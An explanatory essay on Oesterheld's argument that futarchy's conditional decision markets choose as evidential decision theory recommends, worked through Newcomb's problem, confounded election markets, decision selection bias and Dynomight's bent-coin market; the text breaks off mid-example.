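# Oesterheld's "Futarchy implements evidential decision theory"

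## Decision markets and the two theories of choice

In a 2017 post on his blog, "Futarchy implements evidential decision theory", Caspar Oesterheld argued that an organisation which lets betting markets choose its policies will make the choices recommended by evidential decision theory, one of the two main philosophical accounts of rational choice. According to his mentor page at the research fellowship MATS, *Caspar Oesterheld (Redwood, conceptual reasoning capabilities)*, he now works at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, has a doctorate in computer science from Carnegie Mellon University, and has published on the puzzle cases that divide decision theorists.

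The claim joins a proposal about institutions to a dispute in philosophy, and each needs some explaining before the argument can make sense.

### How a decision market works

Futarchy began as a way to get governments to use what well-informed people already know. In a 1999 article, the economist Robin Hanson explained how market estimates conditional on a decision could inform that decision. He soon gave the name "futarchy" to the same idea applied to governance, as he recalls in *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*. Its slogan is to vote on values but bet on beliefs. In the system *Futarchy* describes, elected representatives define and manage a measure of national welfare, while speculators bet on which policies will raise it. A proposal becomes law when market estimates clearly indicate that it would raise this measure.

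Hanson trusts speculators partly because people who lack relevant knowledge either stay out of the market or lose money until they leave. He also cites the markets' forecasting record. Racetrack odds improve on the predictions of racing experts, orange juice futures improve on government weather forecasts, and betting markets have consistently beaten Hewlett Packard's official forecasts of its own printer sales. This is a good record for markets that predict, but it is weaker evidence about markets whose prices someone then acts on, which futarchy requires.

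Hanson and his critics both use the example of a company's board deciding whether to dismiss its chief executive, which is simpler than a legislature. The board opens two markets in which traders buy and sell a contract that pays the company's share price six months from now. Trades in the first market stand only if the board dismisses the chief executive, and trades in the second stand only if the chief executive stays. Suppose the contract trades at $110 in the first market and $100 in the second. Under futarchy, the board should dismiss the chief executive because the price is higher in the first market.

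Suppose a trader bought one contract in the first market at $110. If the board keeps the chief executive, the trader gets her $110 back. If the board goes ahead with the dismissal and the shares stand at $118 six months later, she receives $118 and makes $8. If they stand at $95, she loses $15. Hanson calls this arrangement a called-off bet. It works equally well for yes-or-no outcomes. In *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*, the pseudonymous blogger Dynomight (2025) gives the example of a contract that pays $1 if some event happens and returns the stake if the condition fails. A price of $0.12 can then be read as a 12% probability of the event, given the condition.

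Because of the refund, the trader can ignore every future in which the chief executive stays, since her contract cannot make or lose money there. She only has to judge how the shares will do in the futures where the board dismisses the chief executive, so the price comes to estimate the outcome given that the option is taken. The drawback of the refund is that only one of the two markets pays out on the share price once the board has acted, so nobody finds out whether the price in the other was right.

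*Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021) divides a decision market into a set of conditional prediction markets, one for each action, and a decision rule that turns their forecasts into a choice. The simplest rule always takes the option with the highest price. Under this rule, the prices determine the choice and the board only carries it out. A board can also treat the prices as advice and consider them alongside its lawyers' opinion and its own impressions of the chief executive before making its own choice.

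Traders in an advisory market have to guess what else might sway the board, including facts that come to light only after they have placed their bets. Partly for this reason, Hanson recommends in *Futarchy Details* fixing a clear decision time and having markets "make the decision, not just advise it". Dynomight denies that letting markets decide removes the difficulty. Oesterheld's thesis applies most directly to markets that decide, and it applies to advisory markets to the extent that the people they advise follow the prices.

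Decision markets are used today in cryptocurrency. They govern $50.5 million across 22 decentralised autonomous organisations, according to Galaxy's *Conditional Markets Are Beginning to Blossom* (October 2026). Members of these organisations vote on proposals much as shareholders do (Weiss, *Crypto's most controversial governance idea is making a comeback*, 2026).

### Observing an action and bringing it about

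Under both evidential decision theory (EDT) and causal decision theory (CDT), an agent should choose the action with the highest expected value, calculated by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding the results. The two theories differ in which probabilities they use.

Write U(o) for the value, or utility, of an outcome o, and a for an action. EDT recommends the action with the highest conditional expected value:

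E[U|a] = Σ P(o|a) × U(o)

where the sum runs over all outcomes and P(o|a) is the ordinary conditional probability of o given a. CDT recommends the action with the highest causal expected value:

E[U|do(a)] = Σ P(o|do(a)) × U(o)

where P(o|do(a)) is the probability of o if something from outside sets the action to a. The "do" notation comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, and Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, use it to state the two theories side by side.

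To calculate E[U|a], an agent takes the possibilities she considers, discards those in which she does not take action a, and averages utility over the rest, weighted by probability. The remaining possibilities may differ from the original set in ways that a did not cause. For example, circumstances that would lead her to take a may be more common among them. According to evidential decision theory, the best action is the one she would be most pleased to learn she had taken.

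To calculate E[U|do(a)], an agent needs beliefs about what causes what as well as probabilities. These beliefs can be drawn as a diagram with arrows from causes to effects. The agent cuts the arrows leading into her action, sets the action to a, and follows the arrows leading out of it, updating the probability of everything she reaches. All other probabilities stay the same. Because she has cut the incoming arrows, her action is no longer evidence about what would normally cause it.

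An example from Yudkowsky and Soares shows the difference between what an action indicates and what it causes. Someone can pick up either a $1 bill or a $100 bill, but not both. If an observer learns that she took the $1, he should suspect that she had a good reason, such as a stranger nearby who is paying $1,000 for $1 bills. Given that she took the $1, she may well have come out ahead. But if there is no such stranger, and something moves her hand to the $1 when she was about to take the $100, she is $99 worse off.

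For most decisions the distinction makes no practical difference. The two formulas agree whenever an action is correlated with other things only because it causes them. They can differ when something else explains the correlation, as when a board dismisses its chief executive because it has seen bad accounts that will hurt the share price anyway. The price of a called-off bet estimates the first quantity, E[U|a], but a causal decision theorist on the board would want the second.

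E[U|a] is undefined if a has probability zero, and Yudkowsky and Soares exclude such actions from consideration in EDT. Decision markets have a similar limitation. If all traders are certain that the board will keep the chief executive, they expect every bet in the dismissal market to be refunded, so they have nothing to gain by correcting a wrong price there.

### Newcomb's problem

The standard case in which the two theories lead to opposite choices is Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick first published in 1969. A transparent box holds $1,000, and an opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. An agent may take the opaque box alone or take both. A predictor that has been right 99% of the time has already guessed her choice, and put $1,000,000 in the opaque box only if it predicted that she would take that box alone. The contents of the boxes will not change.

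Suppose that money is all she cares about and that the predictor is equally reliable about both kinds of player. An evidential decision theorist reasons that if she takes one box, there is a 99% chance that it is full, so she expects 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000. If she takes both, there is a 99% chance that the opaque box is empty and she leaves with $1,000, and a 1% chance that the predictor was wrong and she leaves with $1,001,000. That comes to $990 + $10,010 = $11,000, so she takes one box.

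A causal decision theorist reasons that her choice now cannot change whether the box is full. Let p be the probability that it is full. She may not know p, but she must use the same value to evaluate both options. Taking only that box has an expected value of $1,000,000 × p, and taking both has one of $1,000,000 × p + $1,000, so taking both is better by $1,000 whatever p is. If p is 1%, she compares $10,000 with $11,000; if p is 99%, she compares $990,000 with $991,000.

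| Option | Conditional expected value, E[U\|a] | Causal expected value, E[U\|do(a)] |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $990,000 | $1,000,000 × p |
| Take both boxes | $11,000 | $1,000,000 × p + $1,000 |

This hardly depends on the predictor being nearly infallible. With these prizes, the evidential calculation favours one box whenever the predictor is right more than 50.05% of the time, while the causal calculation favours two boxes even if the predictor has never been wrong.

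Philosophers still disagree about who is right. The evidentialists' best argument is that their way of choosing earns more money. Over many rounds of the game, people who take one box average $990,000 and people who take both average $11,000, so the evidentialist can ask the causalist, "if you're so smart, why ain'cha rich?" Greene (2018) discusses this phrase in *Success-First Decision Theories*, but he does not think that the money vindicates EDT, because the success of its followers does not generalise to other problems.

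Causalists argue from dominance. Whatever the opaque box contains, taking both boxes leaves the agent $1,000 richer than taking only the opaque one. A friend who could see inside it and wanted her to get the most money would tell her to take both, whether it was full or empty. Causalists say that one-boxers end up richer because the predictor offered them a better choice to begin with. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz compares the evidentialist's argument to noticing that people who fly First Class are rich and concluding that one ought to fly First Class, even though the passengers had their money before they bought the ticket. An evidentialist will answer that the comparison is unfair, since a traveller knows her bank balance when she books and the agent does not know what is in the box.

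A second case, the smoking lesion problem, is used against EDT. A lesion makes people love smoking and also gives them cancer, while smoking itself does no harm. An agent who enjoys smoking does not know whether she has the lesion. The simple version of EDT recommends that she abstain, because smoking would be bad news about her health, even though abstaining would not protect her. Some evidentialists reply that she can already feel the craving the lesion produces, so she learns nothing more by lighting a cigarette. With this reply, known as the tickle defence, EDT can recommend smoking, but Yudkowsky and Soares note that the resulting version also recommends taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem. They reject both EDT and causal decision theory in favour of a third theory, which recommends smoking and taking one box.

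"Implements evidential decision theory" is not obviously a criticism of futarchy. A causalist will take it as one, because she thinks the prices estimate something that should not guide decisions. But *The Evidentialist's Wager*, which Oesterheld co-wrote with MacAskill, Vallinder and others, argues that an altruist who is unsure between the theories should follow EDT where they conflict, even if she thinks CDT considerably more likely to be true. If EDT is right, her choice is evidence about what many people who reason as she does will choose, so far more may be at stake than the causal effects of her act alone.

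## The argument that market prices follow evidential decision theory

Oesterheld's title states the result without calling it a fault. The argument starts from the refund traders get when a bet is called off, which determines what a contract is worth to them. It then adds the rule that the institution chooses the option with the highest price.

### From the payout to the price

Let U be the outcome in dollars and q the price of a contract on option a. A trader who buys one contract gains U − q if the institution takes a. If it takes anything else, she gets q back and gains nothing. Her expected gain is therefore

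P(a) × (E[U|a] − q) + (1 − P(a)) × 0 = P(a) × (E[U|a] − q)

where P(a) is the probability that the institution takes a. The refund removes every other case, so the outcome enters the formula as E[U|a], and nothing in it refers to what would follow if something outside forced the institution to take a.

The trader expects to profit by buying when the price q is below E[U|a] and by selling when it is above. Buying pushes the price up and selling pushes it down, so trading stops only when q equals E[U|a]. P(a) affects how much she expects to make, but not whether she should buy or sell. Suppose she expects the company's shares to be worth $115 if the board dismisses its chief executive, and the dismissal contract costs $110. If dismissal has a 20% chance, she expects to gain 0.2 × $5 = $1 per contract by buying. If it has a 2% chance, she expects to gain only 10 cents, but she should still buy.

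Once each option's price equals its conditional expected value, E[U|a], an institution that chooses the highest-priced option chooses the one with the highest E[U|a]. This is the option EDT recommends to an agent with the market's probabilities.

Hanson, who invented futarchy, describes the prices in the same way in his slides *Conditional Markets*. He considers a government that wants to know whether moving troops would lead to war. One asset pays $1 if the troops move and war breaks out, and another pays $1 if the troops move, whether or not war breaks out. The rate at which traders exchange the first for the second is P(war and move) / P(move), which is by definition the conditional probability of war given the move. He writes that markets can estimate E(O|D), the expected outcome given the decision. The blog post *conditional prediction markets are evidential not causal* states that such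 markets give P(X|A), not P(X|do(A)).

### Newcomb's problem with a market as the chooser

Oesterheld illustrates his claim with Newcomb's problem. Suppose an institution lets a decision market choose whether it takes one box or both, and the predictor is right about its choice 99% of the time. Let each contract pay $1 for every $1,000 the institution takes home. The one-box contract is then worth $990 given that the institution takes one box, and the two-box contract is worth $11 given that it takes both.

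A trader who prices the contracts by causal reasoning might think that the opaque box has a 50% chance of being full and that the institution's choice cannot change this. She would then value the one-box contract at $500 and the two-box contract at $501. Suppose she buys the two-box contract at $500. If the institution takes one box, she gets her money back. If it takes both, the contract pays $1 in 99 cases out of 100 and $1,001 in the other, so it pays $11 on average and she loses $489. She expected the box to be full half the time, but nearly all the full boxes occur when the institution takes one box and she gets a refund.

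Other traders can profit from her mistake. If the contracts trade at $500 and $501, a trader who trusts the predictor's record can buy a one-box contract and sell a two-box contract. If the institution takes one box, her purchase pays $990 on average, so she gains $490. If it takes both, she keeps the $501 from her sale and pays out $11 on average, so she again gains $490. Trades like hers push the prices towards $990 and $11, so the institution takes one box.

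Changing the estimated chance that the box is full would not fix causal pricing, because a causal trader prices the two-box contract $1 above the one-box contract whatever the estimate is.

One pair of causal prices can persist, however. If the institution has always taken both boxes, traders know that the two-box contract pays $11 on average. A causal reasoner infers that the box is full 1% of the time and prices the one-box contract at $10. The institution then keeps taking both boxes and the market refunds every one-box bet, so nobody loses money on the wrong price. A trader who believes the predictor is equally reliable about one-boxing can break this pattern by bidding the one-box contract above $11. The institution will then take one box, and her contracts will pay $990 on average. The argument works only if such traders exist or the institution sometimes takes one box for other reasons.

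Newcomb's problem is also a counterexample to Hanson's claim in *Decision Selection Bias* that causal and conditional estimates in decision markets differ only when the decision draws on information that the prices lack. Here the prices alone determine the decision, yet the estimates differ. Suppose the market is set to choose one box, so the opaque box is 99% likely to be full. The two-box contract would then be worth $991 if something outside made the institution take both boxes, but it is worth $11 given that the market itself chooses both. The difference arises because the predictor foresaw the market's choice, even though nobody at the institution has kept anything from the traders.

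Causalists need not accept that the market chooses well. In *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, Neal (2026) argues that Newcomb problems are feasible in practice if the predictor only has to be good enough for EDT to recommend one box, and that taking both boxes is rational in these cases. By that reasoning, an institution that follows the market gives up $1,000 every time it plays. The traders' profits do not count against Neal, since a causalist can agree about what the contracts pay and still deny that the institution should base its choice on those payoffs.

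### Traders choose bets, not boxes

The market can follow EDT even if its traders do not believe in it. When a causal decision theorist considers buying a contract, she evaluates her own purchase. If she is a small trader, the purchase affects neither what the institution takes nor what is in the box. She therefore calculates her profit for each combination of choice and contents, weights it by the probability of that combination, and adds the results. Her expected profit is P(a) × (E[U|a] − q), as before. An evidential trader gets the same answer unless her purchase is evidence about the box or about what other traders will do.

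So a causalist can believe that the institution ought to take both boxes and still buy one-box contracts at $900. The trader who lost $489 misapplied her own theory, CDT, by calculating the causal value of the institution's action instead of the causal value of her own action.

Oesterheld (2019) examines a similar division in a paper on approval-directed agency. An agent chooses actions to maximise its reward, and an overseer sets the reward by computing the expected utility of the chosen action. The two may use different decision theories, and Oesterheld works out which theory describes the agent's behaviour in which situations. In a decision market, the payout rule corresponds to the overseer, since it rewards traders for estimating E[U|a], whatever decision theory they would use to run the institution themselves.

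Hanson argues that the market will settle on whichever version of "the outcome if a" wins the most bets, and that decision makers should use the same version. The second claim does not follow from the first. Traders who estimate E[U|a] win because the contracts pay according to it. If a sponsor found a way to pay traders according to causal effects, those who estimated E[U|do(a)] would win instead.

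### Large traders, thin markets and disagreement

A trader's decision theory matters if she is rich enough to change which option has the highest price, because she is then choosing what the institution does as well as betting on the result. Suppose the market is about to close with the one-box contract at $990 and the two-box contract at $11. A wealthy causalist thinks the box is 99% likely to be full, so she expects a two-box contract to pay $991 if she can get the institution to take both boxes. She buys two-box contracts until their price passes $990. If the price rises steadily, she pays about $500 per contract on average and expects to gain about $490 on each. A wealthy evidentialist would expect to lose about $490 per contract on the same trades, because her success in moving the price would be strong evidence that the predictor had foreseen it and left the box empty. If the predictor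 foresees such trades as reliably as it foresees everything else, the causalist will usually lose money, but the institution will have taken both boxes.

Large traders can distort prices in ordinary decisions too. According to *Carroll Mechanisms* (2026), Othman and Sandholm showed that in certain decision markets a fully informed trader with no interest in the decision itself can profit by causing a worse option to win. Suppose option A is worth $100 and trades at $100, while option B is worth $90 but trades at $60. If the trader corrects B's price to $90, the institution takes A and she only gets a refund. If she instead pushes B's price just past $100, paying $80 per contract on average, the institution takes B and she makes $10 on each contract. B's final price is then about $10 above its conditional expected value. *Securities Based Decision Markets* reports more generally that when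 the institution always takes the top-priced option, no payment formula can ensure that honesty is always a forecaster's best policy.

Competition may limit this kind of manipulation. The trader could profit only because B was underpriced by $30. Others who foresee her plan can profit too, if it succeeds, by buying B at $60 before she does. Their purchases raise B's price towards $90. So traders have some incentive to price even an option that probably won't be chosen correctly.

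The incentive may be too weak if few people are trading. Hanson lists thin markets among the potential problems, along with traders' incentives to bias the price. The buyer who expected to gain 10 cents on a $110 dismissal contract would earn more from two weeks' interest at 4% a year, so she may well not correct the mistake. The formula for her expected gain shows which way to trade but omits the cost of tying up her money.

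Disagreement among traders makes it less clear what "the market's" conditional expectation is. Suppose two equally rich traders bet on whether the shares will rise if the board dismisses the chief executive. One thinks dismissal is 90% likely and gives the shares a 20% chance of rising if it happens. The other thinks dismissal is 10% likely and gives the shares an 80% chance. The average of their conditional probabilities is 50%. But averaging their full beliefs first gives dismissal a probability of 50% and dismissal followed by a rise a probability of (18% + 8%) / 2 = 13%, so the conditional probability is 13/50, or 26%. The price could be either figure or a different one, depending on the market's design and how much each trader stakes. The difficulty disappears if the traders' beliefs converge. Otherwise, the institution still follows conditional prices, but these need not be the expectations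 of any single evidential reasoner.

### A box whose contents depend on the prices

In Newcomb's problem, the contents of the box depend on the predicted choice. A participant in an online discussion of decision markets proposed a case where they depend on the predicted prices instead. A decision market determines whether a single box is opened or left shut. The higher-priced option is chosen 75% of the time and a coin flip decides the other 25%, so the lower-priced option still has a 12.5% chance. A powerful computer predicts the prices and puts $1 million in the box if leaving it shut will have the higher price, and nothing otherwise.

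Leaving the box shut always yields nothing. If the contract on leaving it shut has the higher price, the box is full. The contract on opening it will then pay $1 million if the coin flip leads to opening, so traders should bid that contract up. But if the contract on opening finishes with the higher price, the box is empty and that contract is worthless. At least one price is therefore wrong in either case.

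The prices match the conditional values only if they tie at zero and the box is empty. This is a poor result for the institution, which would collect 12.5% × $1 million = $125,000 on average if the prices favoured leaving the box shut. The participant suggested that the prices might settle near $250,000, with leaving the box shut slightly ahead. But buyers of that contract would lose their whole stake every time the box stayed shut, so they would need to hold enough of the other contract to make up the loss.

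Causal decision theory leads to a similar instability. *Can you control the past?* cites Gibbard and Harper's "Death in Damascus" (1978), in which a man must choose between two cities, knowing that Death has predicted his choice and will be waiting there. As soon as he leans towards one city, the other looks safer. In the market, the contract on opening the box likewise loses its value as soon as its price exceeds the alternative's.

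In this example, trading need not push the price to E[U|a], because the argument for that step assumes that E[U|a] stays the same while the price moves. The assumption holds in the market version of Newcomb's problem, where the one-box contract is worth $990 given that the institution takes one box, whatever exact prices led to the choice.

### Repeating what has worked

An agent can also arrive at EDT without any traders. Oesterheld (2018), in *Doing what has worked well in the past*, considers an agent that faces a series of Newcomb-like problems and learns by the law of effect, repeating actions that were followed by high rewards in similar problems. In Newcomb's problem, the agent would have received far higher rewards after taking one box, so it would take one box.

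Oesterheld calls the proof trivial. Over many rounds, the average reward that follows an action approaches the expected reward given that action, E[U|a]. He thinks the result is worth stating because people are often surprised that EDT can be described as doing what has worked well. The result also helps explain how the simple decision-making policies used in artificial intelligence behave in Newcomb-like problems.

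Oesterheld starts from the premise that nobody can test a counterfactual. An agent that took one box never observes what it would have received in that round by taking both. A causalist will say that it would have received $1,000 more, but she infers that figure from how the boxes work, not from the record of rewards. Similarly, when bets on a rejected option are called off, no trader earns anything for knowing what that option would have yielded. The learner's rewards and the traders' payouts depend only on the options actually taken, so both the learner and the market end up comparing the outcomes that tend to accompany each choice.

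The learner has to try each option many times to estimate its reward, while traders who understand the predictor can price a choice that the institution will make only once. The learner also needs the average reward for each action to stay the same as its habits change. If the predictor filled the box according to how often the learner took one box, the learner's record would mix rewards from different habits, and its old averages could mislead it. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, by Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, including Oesterheld, is a later theoretical study of how value-based learning algorithms, which estimate the value of actions from experience, behave in Newcomb-like problems.

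## When conditional prices mislead

An institution that follows conditional prices may choose badly when an option tends to accompany good outcomes without causing them. An ordinary confounder, a factor that influences both which option is taken and how things turn out, is enough to cause this, even without an uncannily accurate predictor.

### An election that changes nothing

In *Prediction Markets are Confounded*, a 2015 post, the blogger Anders_H imagines Americans choosing between Hillary Clinton and Jeb Bush as president. Voters fear that North Korea's leader, Kim Jong-un, will launch a nuclear attack on an American city, so they open a market to find out whether the choice of president affects the risk. Rebels whose leader would not attack have a 3/7 chance of overthrowing Kim. Everyone knows that the world is in one of seven equally likely states, and that in each of them the choice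 of president makes no difference to whether an attack happens.

| State | Kim survives | Winner | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Clinton | Yes |
| 2 | Yes | Clinton | No |
| 3 | Yes | Bush | Yes |
| 4 | Yes | Bush | No |
| 5 | No | Clinton | No |
| 6 | No | Bush | No |
| 7 | No | Bush | No |

An attack happens in two of the seven states, so if an outside intervention installed either candidate, the probability of an attack would be 2/7. But Clinton wins in states 1, 2 and 5, and an attack happens in one of them, so the probability given her victory is 1/3. Bush wins in the other four states, and an attack happens in one of them, so the probability given his victory is 1/4. Called-off bets would trade at 1/3 and 1/4, and voters who followed these prices would elect Bush. The mistake is harmless here because the candidates are equally safe. If Clinton were slightly safer, the same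 prices could lead voters to elect the more dangerous candidate.

The confounder is Kim's survival. Clinton wins in half of the cases where he survives and in only a third of the cases where he falls, so her victory is weak evidence that he is still in power. One commenter pointed out that the example depends on when people learn his fate. If they learn it while the market is still open, the conditional prices no longer differ, because the probability of an attack is 1/2 under either president if Kim survives and zero under either if he falls. Anders_H replied that the problem arises when traders bet before the news comes out and the decision comes after it.

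A recent political example has the same weakness. *From prediction markets to decision markets and beyond* (2026) looks at how the Democrats' odds of winning an election moved with the odds that their candidate, Platner, would drop out. It infers that he was lowering their chances by about 10 percentage points compared with an unknown replacement. The post explicitly assumes that the news behind these movements affected the party's prospects mainly through whether he would withdraw. It adds that trading the two conditional contracts directly would be better than inferring their prices. That would remove the need for inference but not the confounding, because news bad enough to make a candidate withdraw may also hurt whoever replaces him.

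### Decision selection bias

Hanson had been discussing this problem since a talk in October 1999. He calls it decision selection bias, and it arises when information that may sway the decision comes out after traders set conditional prices but before someone decides. In slides from 2002, he warned that prices may contradict the traders' own information if traders expect the deciders to use information that traders lack. He also described the problem there as related to Newcomb's problem. In both cases, the choice is evidence about something it does not cause, such as money in a box or a confidential report that the board has.

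Suppose a company's sales are equally likely to collapse or to hold up. If they collapse, its shares will be worth $100 under a new chief executive and $90 under the present one. If they hold up, the shares will be worth $115 under a new chief executive and $120 under the present one. Traders who don't know which will happen should favour dismissal, since the shares would then be worth $107.50 on average, rather than $105. But if they expect the board to see the sales figures first, they know it will dismiss the chief executive only if sales have collapsed. The contract conditional on dismissal is then worth $100 and the contract conditional on keeping the chief executive is worth $120, so a board that followed the prices would keep the chief executive.

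The board in this example loses nothing, because it can ignore the prices and act on the figures. But if traders had expected the board to wait for the figures, and it had to decide before they arrived, the prices would mislead it.

The hidden fact can also be a motive. In *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*, Dynomight imagines traders who think a replacement would do slightly better than the current chief executive, but have heard rumours that the chair of the board hates him and wants to ruin him. Dismissal would suggest that the rumours are true and that the chair may also damage the company. The dismissal contract therefore trades low, even though dismissal itself would help.

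Hanson thinks such reversals are rare. *Decision Selection Bias* illustrates the problem with an oval on a graph whose axes are the share price if the board dismisses the chief executive and the share price if it keeps him. Traders know only that the truth lies somewhere in the oval, while the board knows the exact point. Hanson chose an oval for which following the market prices leads to the wrong decision, but he also draws many for which it leads to the right one. These drawings show that many correlations are harmless, but not how often real decisions involve the harmful ones.

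There is little evidence from working markets. In the mid-2000s, Ford ran internal markets on whether proposed car features would interest customers if the company tested them in market research. Low and middling prices overestimated customers' interest. One critic of futarchy suspects selection bias. A trader who thinks an in-car vacuum cleaner is a stupid idea may still reason that managers would pay to test it only if they knew something in its favour. But overoptimism among the traders would produce the same pattern.

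### When closing prices alone decide

The main reply to these examples is that the institution should make itself unable to act on hidden information. Anders_H suggests that it commit in advance to choosing by the closing prices alone, and that it reverse all trades on the rejected option. Kim's survival could then affect who becomes president only through the prices. Anyone who had seen the closing prices would learn nothing more about Kim from who won, so the choice would no longer be misleading evidence.

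Hanson's remedies have the same purpose. If insiders keep a say in the decision, he wants them to trade so that the prices reflect what they know. He would also pay more for information just before the institution starts measuring prices, so that news that might otherwise arrive during the measurement period comes out earlier.

An EDT agent who knows her own reasons is in a similar position, like the smoker in the tickle defence who already feels her craving. The closing prices correspond to the craving because they are the institution's only reason for its choice, and everyone can see them.

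This reply does not cover Newcomb's problem, where the predictor foresees the prices themselves. A less obvious limit is that the reply relies on a causal diagram in which everything that influences the choice does so through the prices. *Correlation, Causation, and Choice* argues that such diagrams constrain objective chances but don't directly constrain what a rational agent should believe. Suppose one of two forecasters has the right probabilities for both rain in New Orleans and bad air in Shanghai, but nobody knows which forecaster it is. Rain in New Orleans is evidence that the forecaster who thought it more likely is the right one. If that forecaster also thought bad air in Shanghai more likely, the rain is evidence of bad air there too, although neither city's weather affects the other's.

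Traders can reason about each other in the same way. A high closing price suggests that the optimists knew more than the pessimists. A trader has to bet before she knows the closing price, so she can still learn something about what the other traders knew from the institution's choice.

### Two coins

Dynomight bases an objection on this gap between the bet and the close. A trader thinks a bent coin has a 40% chance of landing heads, and a seller offers her a contract that pays $1 if it does. Before flipping the coin, the seller will scan it with a laser, simulate millions of flips, and refund her unless more than half of them land heads. She should pay at least 50 cents, since the real flip happens only if the coin favours heads. In a second version, a market replaces the scanner, and the flip goes ahead only if the closing price is above 50 cents. Dynomight argues that she should still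 pay somewhat more than 40 cents, because if the market closes that high, traders have probably learned something about the coin.

Higher prices matter only if they keep the best option from having the highest price. A second example shows that this can happen. Coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B always lands the same way, and there is a 59% chance that it always lands heads. When the market closes, the operator flips whichever coin has the higher price, pays $1 per contract if it lands heads, and refunds all bets on the other coin. Given what traders know at the start, A is the better coin.

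Let c be the probability that the operator cancels the bets on B if B always lands tails, and assume that he never cancels them if it always lands heads. Suppose a trader buys a B contract at price q. With probability 0.59, B always lands heads and she gains 1 − q. With probability 0.41 × (1 − c), B always lands tails but the operator flips it anyway, and she loses q. Otherwise she gets a refund. She breaks even when

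0.59 × (1 − q) = 0.41 × (1 − c) × q

and solving for q gives

q = 0.59 / (1 − 0.41c)

If c is zero, B's contract is worth 59 cents. If the market is certain to reject a tails coin, c is 1 and the contract is worth the full dollar. The ranking reverses once c exceeds just 4% or so, because B's contract is then worth more than A's 60 cents.

In 2025 Bolton Bailey, a user of the play-money betting site Manifold, set up this market. His rules promised that everyone would learn what kind of coin B was 24 hours before the close. *Manifold becomes a battleground for a long-standing debate* reports that traders soon bid B up to 90 cents on the dollar. Another user opened derivative markets on both coins to try to correct the prices, but the gap remained. By the formula, 90 cents is a fair price if traders think c is about 84%. Hanson's calculation in *Futarchy's Minor Flaw* also allows for the market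 rejecting a coin that always lands heads. If the market picks the wrong coin equally often whether or not B always lands heads, 90 cents corresponds to an error rate of about 14%.

The distortion ended before the decision. By the time the market closed, everyone had known for a day what coin B would do, and the prices reflected the effect of flipping each coin.

According to the Manifold newsletter, the set-up is artificial because real traders never know the odds exactly, secrets about an option seldom come out on schedule before a decision, and this market's prices alone settled the choice. These objections are not very strong. The formula works with any estimate in place of 0.59, companies publish their results on known dates, and futarchy proposes choosing by the market's own prices. The newsletter also reports that Manifold users later let a market choose their moves in a best-of-seven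 match of rock-paper-scissors and won 4–3, but random guessing could easily have done as well.

### The last trade before the decision

Nate Soares, who co-wrote *Functional Decision Theory*, answered Dynomight in the comments. He accepts that a trader can sensibly overpay for a contract on an option, but only while her own bids do not cause the institution to choose that option. He imagines a market on cancer treatments, one of which is amputating the patient's left leg. There is a 1% chance that scans will show amputation to be the best treatment, and otherwise it is a dumb idea. A trader can buy the contract at little risk, because she will almost certainly get a refund unless the scans favour amputation. But if amputation were about to win only because others had bid it up, she should sell.

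The same applies to the bent coin. Suppose a trader accidentally pushes its price from 40 cents to 51 cents five minutes before the close. Because she caused the rise, she cannot treat the high price as a sign that someone has studied the coin, so she should sell. Soares concludes that a trader should bid an option into first place only if she believes it would be worth the price if the institution took it. On this view, the prices of options that will probably lose are unreliable, but Dynomight's argument gives no reason to distrust the choice of the winner. Dynomight agrees that a trader who knows she is the last to bid should bid honestly, but worries that everyone would then wait until the last second.

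Bailey's market fits Soares's account. B led for much of the trading, but the operator did not have to flip it just because it was ahead before the reveal.

The account fails if traders cannot tell when the decision will come. In another version of the experiment, Dynomight has the operator draw a number from 1 to 30 each day. If it is 1, he closes the market and flips the leading coin. If it is 2, he reveals the nature of coin B. Any other number changes nothing. The close and the reveal are equally likely to come first, so c is 1/2 and a B contract is worth 0.59/0.795, or about 74 cents. If the close comes first, the operator flips B, even though it is the worse coin given everything anyone in the market knows.

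Even a trader who understands all this can profit here by pushing B past A. Suppose she buys at 61 cents. Half the time the market closes first, and she loses 2 cents on average. Half the time the reveal comes first, and she then has a 59% chance of gaining 39 cents and a 41% chance of a refund. Overall, she gains about 10.5 cents on average. Soares's rule therefore needs a further condition, that no news can arrive between the trade and the decision.

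Hanson agrees that both versions raise B's price far above 59 cents and that basing decisions on such prices would be a mistake. His advice about letting information arrive between price and decision is "Don't do that." An institution that does not know when it will want to decide can open a market just before each possible decision time, with options to flip A, flip B, or wait. A bet on B then stands only if the operator flips B immediately, so before the reveal it is worth 59 cents. Waiting, if it is sure to bring the reveal, is worth 0.59 + 0.41 × 0.60, or about 84 cents, minus any loss from delay. These markets remove the bias, but the institution needs a new one each time, and traders would have little reason to study the coins because bets on either would usually be refunded.

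### Is the market still evidential?

Dynomight thinks futarchy satisfies neither EDT nor CDT, and the coin example seems to support this. Someone who knew only what Bailey's traders knew before the reveal and had to flip a coin immediately would flip A under either theory, but the traders priced B at 90 cents.

But the 90 cents was an estimate of the chance of heads given that the operator would flip B at the close, a day after everyone had learned what B was. If he flips B then, it is very probably a heads coin, so the price was a reasonable estimate of E[U|a] on the traders' information. The person who must choose immediately would be flipping B without knowing what it is, so the choice to flip it is no evidence about the coin. At the close, the traders and the operator knew the same things. An EDT agent choosing at that point would flip B if it always landed heads and A if it did not.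 A causal decision theorist would do the same, and accurate market prices would lead to the same choice.

Dynomight is right about the version with a random close. If the market closes before the reveal, it chooses B, while an EDT agent who knew that it was time to choose and that B's nature was still secret would choose A. The price of 74 cents was a correct conditional expectation just before the draw, when traders did not know whether the market was about to close, but it was out of date as soon as the operator drew a 1. Oesterheld's description of how traders arrive at prices still holds, but his conclusion about futarchy must be qualified: it chooses as EDT recommends only if the traders who set the final prices know everything relevant that is known when the choice is made, including that the choice is being made now.

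### The Bronze Bull

The critic who suspects selection bias at Ford argued in January 2026 that giving the market full control does not remove confounders, because traders create their own. In the critic's example, the market decides whether to spend half a billion dollars on a giant bronze bull in Times Square as a monument to prosperity. The statue would slightly reduce national welfare. But traders expect the market to approve it mainly when the economy is strong, so they take approval as a sign of a strong economy and pay more for the approval contract.

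Suppose good and bad times are equally likely, and welfare is 0.5 higher in good times. The market approves the bull with probability 0.8 in good times and 0.2 in bad times, and building it lowers welfare by 0.1 in either case. The probability of good times given approval is then

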